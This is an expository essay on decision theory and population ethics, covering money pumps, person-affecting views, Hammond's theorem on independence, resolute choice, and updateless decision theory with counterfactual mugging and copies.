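| Receive $0.01, and Alice will not exist | It is neutral about creating her, so the cent decides | −$0.98 |

The agent has paid 98 cents to return to where it began. The trades involve no uncertainty, so the problem does not come from independence. If neutrality means indifference, the agent considers a world without Alice exactly as good as one where she is slightly happy or one where she is very happy. By transitivity, it should then be indifferent between the two worlds where Alice exists, but it isn't.

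Giving some weight to new lives does not solve the problem. Suppose a very happy life is worth 2 units, a slightly happy one is worth 0.5, and the agent divides these values by ten when deciding whether to create someone. It will choose to create the slightly happy life without compensation, give up 1 unit to replace it with the very happy one, and then accept 0.5 units to cancel that life.

Some person-affecting views avoid the pump because they count fewer people. An agent who cares only about people already alive refuses the second trade, since Alice is not yet alive. An agent who cares only about people who will exist whatever it does also refuses, because the third trade could still prevent Alice from existing. But these agents will not spend a dollar to make a slightly happy future life very happy.

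### Looking ahead

Another reply is that a sensible agent would foresee the later trades and reason backwards from the third, a method called backward induction. It knows that it would accept the last cent, so paying the dollar would leave it 98 cents poorer in a world without Alice. It therefore takes the first cent and stops. This avoids a sure loss but leaves Alice only slightly happy. The agent would have preferred to pay the dollar and leave her very happy, but it can't carry out that plan because it knows it would go on to accept the last trade.

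Ranking whole plans at the start instead would not tell the agent which to follow, because its preferences form a cycle. It prefers making only the first trade, which leaves it one cent richer with a slightly happy Alice, to making no trades. It prefers making both trades, which leaves it 99 cents poorer with a very happy Alice, to making only the first. But it prefers making no trades to making both.

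Actualism does not have to lead to this circle, but Gustafsson shows that looking ahead can harm the people whom actualists count. In one of his cases, the agent can stop immediately or go on to a second choice.

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2 | – |
| Go on, then create Bob | 1 | 7 |
| Go on, then do not create Bob | 3 | – |

Gustafsson stipulates that the agent will stop, and that it would create Bob if it reached the second choice. Bob would then be actual, so he would count. Creating him would give a total of 8 instead of 3, or an average of 4 instead of 3, so both total and average actualists would approve. But at the first choice, only Alice counts. The agent foresees that going on would leave her with 1, so it stops and she gets 2. Yet if it had gone on and not created Bob, Alice would have got 3, and she would still have been the only person.

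An actualist who ranks whole plans avoids the problem in this case. At the start, the best plan for Alice is to go on and not create Bob, so the agent should go on. But Gustafsson gives another case with up to three choices.

| Plan | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first choice | 1 | – |
| Go on, then stop at the second choice | 2 | −8 |
| Go on twice, then create Bob | −2 | −2 |
| Go on twice, then do not create Bob | −1 | – |

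The agent will stop at the first choice, so only Alice counts there. The best plan for her gives her 2, so the agent ought to go on. If it did, its later choices would create Bob, and he would count too. The best remaining plan would then be to go on again and not create him. An agent that followed this advice at every step would leave Alice at −1, although stopping at once would have given her 1. If it instead committed to the plan that looked best at the start, it would create Bob at −8 to gain one unit for Alice.

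These results depend on what the agent would do at choices it never reaches, which Gustafsson stipulates. That does not weaken them much, because the actualist's advice is supposed to work for agents whatever they would do at those choices. In the last case, no sequence of choices open to the agent would comply with the plan-ranking theory at every step.

### Two possible children

Thornley's argument is meant to apply to every person-affecting view, actualist or not. Suppose an agent must create either Amy, with a barely good life at level 1, or Bobby, with a wonderful life at level 100. A narrow person-affecting view permits either choice, while a wide one requires the agent to create Bobby.

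Now suppose the agent can also create both at level 10. If a narrow view still permits creating Amy alone, it does so even though creating both would be better for her and would give everyone an equally good life. If it permits creating both, it lets the agent reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. And if it permits only creating Bobby alone, then creating Amy alone, which was permissible before, has become wrong because of an added option that the agent is not permitted to choose.

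Wide views avoid this but have trouble when the choices come one after the other. Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy at level 1, and pulling the right one prevents the existence of Bobby, who would have lived at level 100. Person-affecting views permit either pulling or not pulling each lever when it is considered separately. If somebody ties the levers together, the agent has to choose between Amy and Bobby, and a wide view forbids pulling them. A view that permits pulling the levers one at a time but not together makes the permissibility of the same outcome depend on whether the levers are tied.

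The view could instead require an agent who has already created Amy to create Bobby. Whether a woman may decline to have a second child would then depend on how her first child's life compares with the life the second would have, even if she had the first decades earlier. A defender could limit this requirement to cases where she foresaw the later choice or intended to decline it. Thornley replies that Amy already exists and Bobby's prospects are the same whatever happened before, so the past matters to nobody affected by the present choice. This objection is weaker against someone who thinks plans can create obligations, but they must then explain to whom the obligation is owed.

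EJT also presents an argument by Tomi Francis against the claim that adding happy people does not improve the world.

| | 100 existing people | 10 billion new people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | – |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because it benefits everyone in A and the new people have good lives. C seems better than B, because it makes a hundred people only slightly worse off and greatly benefits ten billion. By transitivity, C is better than A, although the only difference is that C adds ten billion happy people. A defender can say that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, since B deprives the new people of what they would have in C. This reply gives up a single ranking of outcomes that holds whatever options are available, as the regretful agents did earlier.

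### Averages when existence is uncertain

An average utilitarian counts everyone who exists in an outcome, so it can rank outcomes regardless of which one is actual. Under uncertainty, the agent must also decide how to count someone who exists only if a coin lands heads. Gustafsson and Spears (2023) compare two answers in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*.

- Ex ante average utilitarianism works out each possible person's expected welfare on the assumption that he or she exists, and then averages over the possible people.
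- Ex post average utilitarianism ranks options by expected average welfare, as the agent in the astronomer example did.

In the following example, the two states are equally likely.

| | A, state 1 | A, state 2 | B, state 1 | B, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | – | 6 | 2 |
| Bob | 5 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Under A, Ann's expected welfare if she exists is 5 and Bob's is 3, for an ex ante average of 4. Under B, Ann's is 4 and Bob's is 2, for an average of 3. A is therefore better on the ex ante view, although B has the higher average in both states. This violates statewise dominance, the rule that an option is better if it turns out better in every state. The error comes from ignoring how likely people are to exist, since Ann gets half the weight in A's average even though she has only an even chance of existing.

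An agent that follows the ex post view cannot make this mistake, because it maximises the expected value of a fixed function of outcomes. A second example shows the problem with this view.

| | A, state 1 | A, state 2 | B, state 1 | B, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The expected average is 4 under A and 3 under B, so A is better on the ex post view. But the choice makes no difference to Ann, and B is better for Bob, who gets an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1. B has the lower expected average because Bob gets his 9 in the state where Ann also exists, and her low welfare lowers the average. If Ann had 2 under B instead of 1, B would be better for both of them, but its expected average would still be only 3.25.

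Unlike the objection about ancient Egypt, this one does not depend on varying how well an unaffected person lives. Egalitarians have a possible reply, because A gives Ann and Bob equal welfare in state 1 and B does not. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) discusses a comparison of this kind and allows that an egalitarian might accept worse prospects for Bob to ensure equality. An average utilitarian cannot give this reply, because average utilitarianism gives equality no weight.

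### Thomas on happy and miserable lives

The asymmetry also causes problems under uncertainty. On one version, the agent should minimise harm, where a person's harm is the amount by which they could have been better off, and non-existence counts as zero. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers a child who will almost certainly live at level 100 but has a minute chance of living at −1. Creating the child carries some expected harm and not creating it carries none, so minimising expected harm rules out having almost any child. Comparing expected welfare given existence is no better, because it would favour creating someone who is certain to live at −10 over a tiny chance of creating someone at −11.

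Thomas proposes three principles that say when an agent must treat two choices alike.

- Personwise supervenience: each person has the same chance of each combination of welfare levels across the options.
- Statewise supervenience: in each state, the same number of people face each combination of welfare levels across the options.
- Scale invariance: one choice is a copy of the other with every person multiplied by the same number.

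Suppose an agent can create three people or nobody, and that three states are equally likely.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Every state contains two people at 10 and one at −1, so by the statewise principle the agent must treat the choice like creating two people with happy lives and one with a slightly bad life for certain. Each person has a 2/3 chance of 10 and a 1/3 chance of −1, so by the other two principles the agent must treat the choice like creating a single person with those chances. So anyone who thinks it permissible to have a child with such prospects must also permit creating a group in which a third of the people have slightly bad lives.

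Thomas proves that, given these principles, an agent's verdicts about cases without uncertainty determine its verdicts about all other cases. Its verdicts about cases with only one possible person do too. The principles exclude some concerns that other agents have, such as Diamond's preference for a coin toss, which the statewise principle rules out. But they are compatible with expected utility. If the agent maximises total welfare when there is no uncertainty, they imply that it should maximise expected total welfare when there is.

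The asymmetry makes the agent violate transitivity. The agent ought to create a very happy Alice rather than a slightly happy one, but if the choice is between creating either one of them and creating no Alice, both options are permitted. Thomas accepts this and borrows a rule from voting theory for choices among more than two options. The rule excludes option A if a chain of steps leads from A to some option B, with each step supported by a reason of at least a certain strength, and no chain that strong leads back from B to A.

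The rule can prevent the loss if it is applied to the final positions in Alice's trades. Suppose making her very happy instead of slightly happy is worth $10 to the agent. The reason to move from no trades to a slightly happy Alice is worth one cent, the reason to move from a slightly happy Alice to a very happy one is worth $9, and the reason to move from a very happy Alice back to no trades is worth 99 cents. The one-cent reason is the weakest, so the rule leaves only the option of making no trades. Under a softer version of the asymmetry, Alice's good life can offset the cost of creating her, and the rule instead requires the agent to pay for a very happy Alice.

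But the rule also violates contraction consistency, the requirement that an option permissible on a large menu stay permissible when other options are removed. Making no trades is permissible on the full menu, but if the only alternative is one cent with a slightly happy Alice, the agent must take the cent. The rule covers only a single choice from a full menu, so an agent who applied it to each trade separately would still lose its 98 cents.

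One could keep transitivity by giving up completeness instead. Adding a happy person would then make the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either, so a single cent would no longer decide which option is better. Thomas notes that a view of this kind fits both the asymmetry and expected value theory. Its drawback is that it never requires the agent to create anyone, even when doing so would also greatly benefit people who already exist.

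Wide versions of the asymmetry also conflict with expected utility in another case. Suppose one act creates Eve at level 1 if a coin lands heads, another creates her at level 10 if it lands tails, and each creates nobody otherwise. If the agent knew how the coin would land, either act would be permissible, since the choice would be between creating one happy person and creating nobody. Savage's businessman, who would buy whichever candidate won, would conclude that either act is also permissible when the agent doesn't know how the coin will land. Thomas's narrow views agree, but his wide views require the second act, because both acts create the same expected number of people and the second gives more expected welfare.

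## Testing the preferences over a sequence of choices

Savage's businessman can decide before the election because he would make the same choice whoever won. An agent who takes A and D in Allais's urn may not be able to decide in advance like this. Suppose an organiser runs the choice between C and D in two stages. He draws the ball and announces whether it is red. If it is, the agent gets nothing. If it isn't, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain and a lottery L, with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing.

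A plan to take the million gives the agent the same chances as C, and a plan to take L gives it the same chances as D. Before the draw, the agent prefers D. But when it hears that the ball isn't red, it may find a sure million too good to risk, for the same reason that it preferred A to B.

### Paying twice for the same ticket

A trader can profit from this change of mind. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket for C. Before the draw, the trader offers to exchange it for a ticket for D at a price of $1, and the agent accepts. If the ball is red, neither ticket pays, and the agent has lost $1. If the ball isn't red, the trader offers C back for another $1. The agent accepts again, and now has its original ticket and $2 less. Whatever the colour of the ball, the agent would have done better not to trade.

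An agent that prefers A to B and D to C suffers this loss only if, after the announcement, it also values its options as if the ball could never have been red. The son in Machina's example similarly wanted his mother to forget the first toss. An agent that still takes the earlier risk into account need not change its mind.

The disappointed agent described earlier shows the difference. It values $5 million at 1 and $1 million at 0.9, and weights elation by 0.2 and disappointment by 0.5.

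| | C (the sure million, if not red) | D (lottery L, if not red) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 0.0726 | 0.0730 |
| After "not red", with a new expectation | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| After "not red", with the original expectation | 1.060 | 1.068 |

If the agent forms a new expectation after the announcement, L raises that expectation to 0.91. Getting nothing would then lower its utility by 0.45, so it takes the million. If it still has its expectation from before the draw, about 0.1, getting nothing would lower its utility by only 0.05, so it keeps D. In that case, the trader has earned $1 for a ticket the agent actually prefers, and has nothing more to sell.

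### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, proved a general result about decision trees, which are diagrams that branch wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. In its simplest form, the result is that an agent must satisfy independence if it is dynamically consistent and always considers only what is still possible.

In the urn example, if the ball isn't red, the agent has the same two options whether a red ball would have paid $1 million, as under A and B, or nothing, as under C and D. An agent that looks only at what is still possible makes the same choice in both cases. If it is dynamically consistent, it must also have preferred the corresponding plan before the draw. So it prefers A to B if and only if it prefers C to D. The argument also assumes that the agent values a plan the same as a one-stage lottery with the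 same overall probabilities.

Hammond divides up the assumptions slightly differently. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a summary of the paper that an AI model wrote and that Hammond called very good. It lists these requirements:

- If two trees make the same consequences available, the agent must end up with the same consequences in both, whatever their shape.
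- What the agent should do at any point in a tree must not depend on how it got there.
- The agent must have a rule for every finite tree that one could build from the consequences.

Together these imply completeness, transitivity and independence. If small changes in the probabilities also never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent must maximise expected utility.

The theorem requires a rule for every tree, which causes trouble for agents who care about past risks. Hammond lets a consequence include regret, or even the way the agent decided. But if a consequence also includes the real chance of winning, some of the trees are impossible, like the lotteries discussed earlier. Such an agent cannot meet the requirement, so it can reject the theorem.

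Completeness also comes partly from the set-up. The output of the agent's rule must always include at least one acceptable option, so an agent that cannot compare two options and picks one arbitrarily looks the same as one that finds them equally good. In a comment on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that a result about behaviour does not show that an agent ought to have complete preferences while it deliberates.

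An agent that cares about people it cannot affect can meet all of Hammond's conditions. An average utilitarian, for example, can treat whole worlds as consequences and maximise expected average utility at every point in the decision tree. It may pay for news about distant people, but it never pays to undo its own choices, as long as it keeps counting people after they die.

Hill (2020) disputes the usual lesson of such results. He argues that standard treatments misstate dynamic consistency, and that a better formulation does not conflict with theories that reject independence.

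### Preferring D without paying twice

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post by Ihor on the forum LessWrong, stresses that Hammond's theorem makes independence sufficient for avoiding such losses, but not necessary. An agent who prefers D can respond to the trader in several ways.

| Agent | Before the draw | If the ball isn't red | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Pays $1 for D | Pays $1 for C | C, minus $2 |
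| Sophisticated | Keeps C | Keeps C | C |
| Counts past risks | Pays $1 for D | Keeps D because it still prefers it | D, minus $1 |
| Resolute | Pays $1 for D | Keeps D because it planned to | D, minus $1 |

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. It foresees that it would exchange D for C, so it never buys D. This avoids the sure loss but leaves it with a ticket it likes less than D minus a dollar.

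Such an agent would also pay extra for a version of D that it could not exchange, even though it could keep an ordinary D for free. In a comment on Ihor's post, Thornley notes that by the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. By that definition, a sophisticated agent can be money-pumped too.

Being unable to commit oneself can be very expensive. Another comment adapts a case by Derek Parfit in which a man is stranded in the desert. A driver who can read his intentions will take him to town only if he will pay $100 on arrival. The man cares only about himself and knows that once he is in town he will have no reason to pay, so the driver leaves him to die. Suppose he values his life at $1 million. He would give $999,999 to anyone who promised him $100.01 if he paid the driver. He would then gain a cent by paying once in town,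 so the driver would take him, and he would end up $1.01 better off than if he had died. His trouble is that he cannot keep to a plan, even though he may satisfy all four axioms at every moment.

A sophisticated agent may refuse free information. In the urn example, it would rather not hear whether the ball is red, because it can then choose D without being tempted to exchange it. Peter Wakker used this kind of aversion to information in 1988 to defend independence. An expected utility maximiser has no reason to avoid the announcement, since it would make the same choice either way.

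Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, replied that the argument depends on one draw settling both options. With separate urns for C and D, an agent that hears both results before choosing can take a ticket whose ball isn't red, if there is one. The chance that at least one ball isn't red is 1 − 0.89², or about 21%, compared with 11% for either ticket alone, so the agent should want to hear the results first.

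In the same commentaries, David Kelsey asked whether refusing news is irrational. Someone might not want to live with the knowledge that she has a gene that will kill her at about 40, and so refuse to be tested for it. But she dislikes the knowledge itself, whereas the agent with the urn avoids the news only because it doesn't trust its own later choice.

Machina's solution, letting past risks still matter, removes the temptation. After the announcement, the agent still counts the 89% chance of a red ball, so it still prefers D. But two people with identical prospects may then have to choose differently. Suppose each is about to choose between a sure $1 million and L, after a draw in which a red ball would have paid one of them $1 million and the other nothing. If both have Allais's preferences, the first takes the sure $1 million and the second takes L, even if the draws took place years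 ago.

The mother had good reason to remember the toss, because her son had already had his chance. It is less clear why a red ball that nobody drew should matter. A disappointed agent can say that its hopes are still low, but hopes adjust, and the agent may change its mind if the organiser waits long enough between the announcement and the choice.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed another remedy, resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans at the start, picks the best one, and carries it out even if another action later looks better. Ihor defends this approach, and Thornley answers with a dilemma from Gustafsson. If the agent still prefers the million when the time comes to take L, it acts against its own preferences by taking L, but if it has come to prefer L, it has replaced the preferences it was supposed to be defending.

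Ihor replies that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events and has not changed. This avoids the dilemma, but it makes the resolute agent much like Machina's agent, whose choices depend on risks that have already passed.

Comparing whole plans is also laborious. Suppose an agent will hear three yes-or-no messages and choose between two actions after each. It has 14 possible situations to plan for, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies. An expected utility maximiser can instead work backwards and choose an action for each situation separately. In the 1989 commentaries, Irving LaValle pointed out that an agent who violates independence cannot replace later parts of a tree with a single value in this way. To be confident of its choice, it would need a tree that covers everything relevant in "the future of the universe".

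Resolute choice gives special importance to the moment when the agent makes its plan. One of Ihor's readers objects that this suits little beyond toy problems that start when the game starts. For example, an agent who first hears of the urn after the announcement has made no earlier plan to follow.

### Choosing a policy after the fact

Updateless decision theory, which Dai wrote up in 2009, covers agents who never had the chance to plan. Most theories tell an agent to set aside every possibility that it has ruled out, and then to pick the best action for the possibilities that remain. An updateless agent instead asks which policy was best from its starting viewpoint, and does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. If P(w) is the starting probability of world w, it picks the policy with the greatest value of

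V(policy) = the sum of P(w) × u(what happens in w under the policy) over all worlds w.

The best-known test case is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. An imaginary being called Omega predicts people's choices perfectly and tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin lands tails, and Omega explains the rules before asking for the money.

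Before the agent learns how the coin landed, the policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, or $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent therefore pays on tails, although it knows that it will get nothing in return. It would pay even with a biased coin, as long as the chance of heads was above 1/101. An agent that updates on tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses.

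Both agents would want to commit to paying if they knew about the game before the toss. The dispute is about an agent who learns of the game only after the toss. In the discussion of Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), one reader argues that the game is over, and that paying $100 in this branch cannot earn money in another. Another would keep the $100 and then become the kind of person who pays, but only if there was a good chance of meeting Omega again. Nesov answers that the agent was already following some policy, whether or not it had thought about it.

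The theory also needs a starting viewpoint, which is easy to find for a fair coin but not for most other things. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (MBlume, 2009) replaces the coin with a marble in an urn. If the marble is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives the agent 1,000 units, provided the agent would have agreed to the request on blue. The agent's confidence in red has risen and fallen over years of studying the urn. Omega now reveals that the marble is blue.

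The policy of paying is worth 400 when evaluated from a point when the agent was 70% confident in red, and −200 from a point when it was 40% confident. The agent must not count Omega's announcement as evidence here, or it would always refuse. But it is unclear how much of the earlier evidence it should count, and whether it pays depends on this.

### Not knowing which copy one is

Dai came to this theory partly through a problem about copies. Samuelson's defence of independence assumes that only one of the possible results happens. Dai observed that this assumption fails when an agent is unsure which of two copies it is, because both copies exist.

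In his example, someone copies a woman in her sleep, and she and her copy wake in identical rooms. Neither knows whether she is the original. They want at least one of them to be immune to a disease, and there are two vaccines. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Each room has three buttons, and the two women, who reason alike, will press the same one.

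| Button | What the woman who presses it gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vaccine 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Vaccine 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Vaccine 1 if she is the original, vaccine 2 if she is the copy | 1 |

To each woman, the third button looks like an even lottery between the two vaccines. The independence axiom implies that it cannot be better than both of the other buttons, yet she clearly ought to press it. Diamond's observer likewise preferred a coin toss to giving the kidney to either patient outright, but only one patient could get the kidney, whereas here both results of the "lottery" happen.

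The conflict disappears if outcomes are whole worlds. The third button then has the highest expected utility, because it is certain to lead to a world in which each woman has a different vaccine. But the calculation no longer includes her uncertainty about which copy she is. Dai concluded that the probability of being in a particular place would need a new meaning, tied to its use in decisions. Nesov suggested choosing one strategy for all the copies, which must prescribe the same action in situations they cannot tell apart. Dai wrote up the updateless theory about two months later.

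### A ticket for every copy

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) works out what such agents should pay for a bet. In one version of his problem, a machine creates one person if a fair coin lands heads, and two identical people in separate rooms if it lands tails. The machine then offers each person it created a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

Philosophers disagree about how likely these people should think tails is. Some say 1/2, because the coin is fair, and others say 2/3, because two of the three people who might be in a room are there on tails. Armstrong avoids this dispute. Since the copies are identical, they all buy or all refuse, so he asks what price would be worth paying, as judged before the toss.

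If the copies add up everyone's welfare, buying at a price of x is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

so they pay up to £2/3. If they average welfare over the copies, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so they pay up to £1/2. These prices match the two disputed probabilities, although both calculations give tails a probability of 1/2.

A copy must not combine the two approaches, because that would count her existence twice. If she raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and also counts both tickets on tails, she values buying at ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x and pays up to 80p. At a price of 75p, the copies' expected combined loss before the toss would be 12.5p.

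The average utilitarian's price also depends on people who have no part in the bet. If n other people exist, the highest acceptable price is

x = 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n).

| Other people | Highest price |
|---|---|
| 0 | £0.50 |
| 1 | £0.57 |
| 10 | £0.65 |
| 100 | £0.66 |

As n grows, the price approaches the total utilitarian's 2/3. We would expect this from Tarsney and Thomas's theorem, because buying doesn't change how many people exist, so the critical level cancels out. These agents differ only in whose welfare they count, though someone who saw only the prices might think they disagreed about the coin.

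Selfish copies also differ in how much they will pay. Suppose a copy cares about her own ticket on tails and about whoever exists on heads, since that person would be exactly like her. She then pays up to 1/2, like the average utilitarian. But suppose she cares only about her own body. If the coin lands heads, there is an even chance that her body never existed, in which case she loses nothing. Buying at price x is then worth ½(1 − x) − ¼x, so she pays up to 2/3.

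For these selfish cases, Armstrong needs an extra principle that agents act the same way in any two situations where the linked choices and each agent's payoffs are the same. He notes that a causal decision theorist, who counts only what an action causes, could object because one copy's choice does not cause the other's. Agents who are not identical must also agree on how to divide the gains from acting together. Armstrong calls his theory the version of updateless decision theory for problems of this kind, and claims only that following it brings certain gains, not that it is ideal.

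### Caring about absent people and choosing as if for them

Someone can pay Omega without caring about a version of herself who never got rich. In the calculation above, her utility in each world was the money she had in that world. She paid because her choice rule compared policies across both worlds. An average utilitarian does have the distant people in its utility function, and it can use either choice rule.

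| | Updates, then picks an action | Picks a policy from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about her own money | Refuses Omega; ignores distant people | Pays Omega; ignores distant people |
| Cares about average welfare | Distant people can change her local choices | Distant people can too, and so can worlds that she has ruled out |

Without predictors or copies, the agent's choice has no link to what happens elsewhere, so the agent has no reason to pay Omega. But whether the average utilitarian adds the ten newcomers still depends on the welfare of distant people, so this dependence comes from its utility function.

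An agent that updates could imitate the one that pays Omega by adding the other world's money to its utility function. With a fair coin, it would value each dollar it would have received on heads as much as a dollar of its own. If heads had probability p, the weight would be p/(1 − p). But its utility function would then have to change with the odds of every new game, so it is simpler to model the two agents as having different choice rules.

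In one of Nesov's cases, a coin toss decides which of two agents will ever exist. The one who exists can produce either 1 unit of what it values or 3 units of what the other would have valued. Before the toss, the expected amount of what each agent values is 0.5 units if each would serve its own values, and 1.5 units if each would serve the other's. Nesov calls serving the other's values in this way trade between possible worlds.

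When the time comes to deliver, the other party does not exist and never will. An agent that updates keeps the unit for itself unless it already cares about the other's values. An updateless agent may deliver without caring about them, but only if it has good reason to think the other would have done the same.

Caring about absent people therefore doesn't require a new class of decision theory, as long as outcomes can include their lives. Predictors and copies are a reason to choose policies instead of single actions, but an agent can still choose the policy with the highest expected utility. The two-stage urn involves no predictors or copies, so an agent who prefers D there must either count past risks as part of its outcomes or violate independence when it ranks lotteries.

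### Whether choosing policies drops independence

In 2026, Ihor's post prompted a dispute about this last possibility. Ihor quotes a 2022 comment by Scott Garrabrant, who considers expected utility maximisation a mistake. Garrabrant says that every argument he knows for maximising expected utility assumes that an agent, after making an observation, stops caring about the worlds where it would have observed something else. Ihor concludes that the most stable agents may be those that violate the independence axiom. One reader replied that an updateless agent's separate actions may seem to violate the axiom, but the agent "still obeys independence when choosing a policy".

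In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid after tails and nothing to one that would have refused. After tails, keeping the $100 is better than giving it away, but independence does not require this preference to hold once the heads branch is mixed in. The axiom applies only when both options are mixed with the same third lottery, and here the heads payoff depends on whether the agent would pay. As policies, paying gives an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and refusing gives zero for certain. An agent that ranks these policies by expected money satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

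Garrabrant's point about the justification still stands. Hammond's argument requires the agent to consider only what is still possible, which an updateless agent does not do. Such an agent could rank D above C, adopt D as its policy and keep to D after the announcement. Since it never reconsiders, the trader cannot sell it C again. An agent that chooses policies can therefore drop independence without a sure loss, but it does not have to. Dai's own version kept expected utility. In the 2026 discussion, he recalled that he had called this a temporary placeholder for dealing with uncertainty about mathematics, and said that as far as he knew the problem was still open.

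Ihor's main example of an agent that safely drops independence is one that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth. Suppose it can repeatedly bet everything it has on a fair coin, gaining 50% or losing 40% each time. The average gain is 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what it had, so it refuses. Some readers pointed out that an expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth also refuses. Ihor replied that the two differ when gains add instead of multiplying, but the readers were not persuaded. Sticking to a plan does not distinguish the agent from expected utility maximisers, since they do that too.

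There may also be reasons for independence that do not rely on updating. In 2012, Benja Fallenstein imagined an adviser who compares complete plans, each covering every situation, and picks the one whose possible outcomes are best overall. If the outcomes already include everything the agent cares about, she argued, the adviser should satisfy independence. Ihor accepts this for such an adviser but denies that an agent living through time resembles it. Another reader answered that an updateless agent also chooses its policy from outside time. If so, Fallenstein's argument applies to the agents Ihor relies on for support. An updateless agent who prefers A and D would then have to say what its outcomes leave out, or explain why the way the chances combine should matter in itself.
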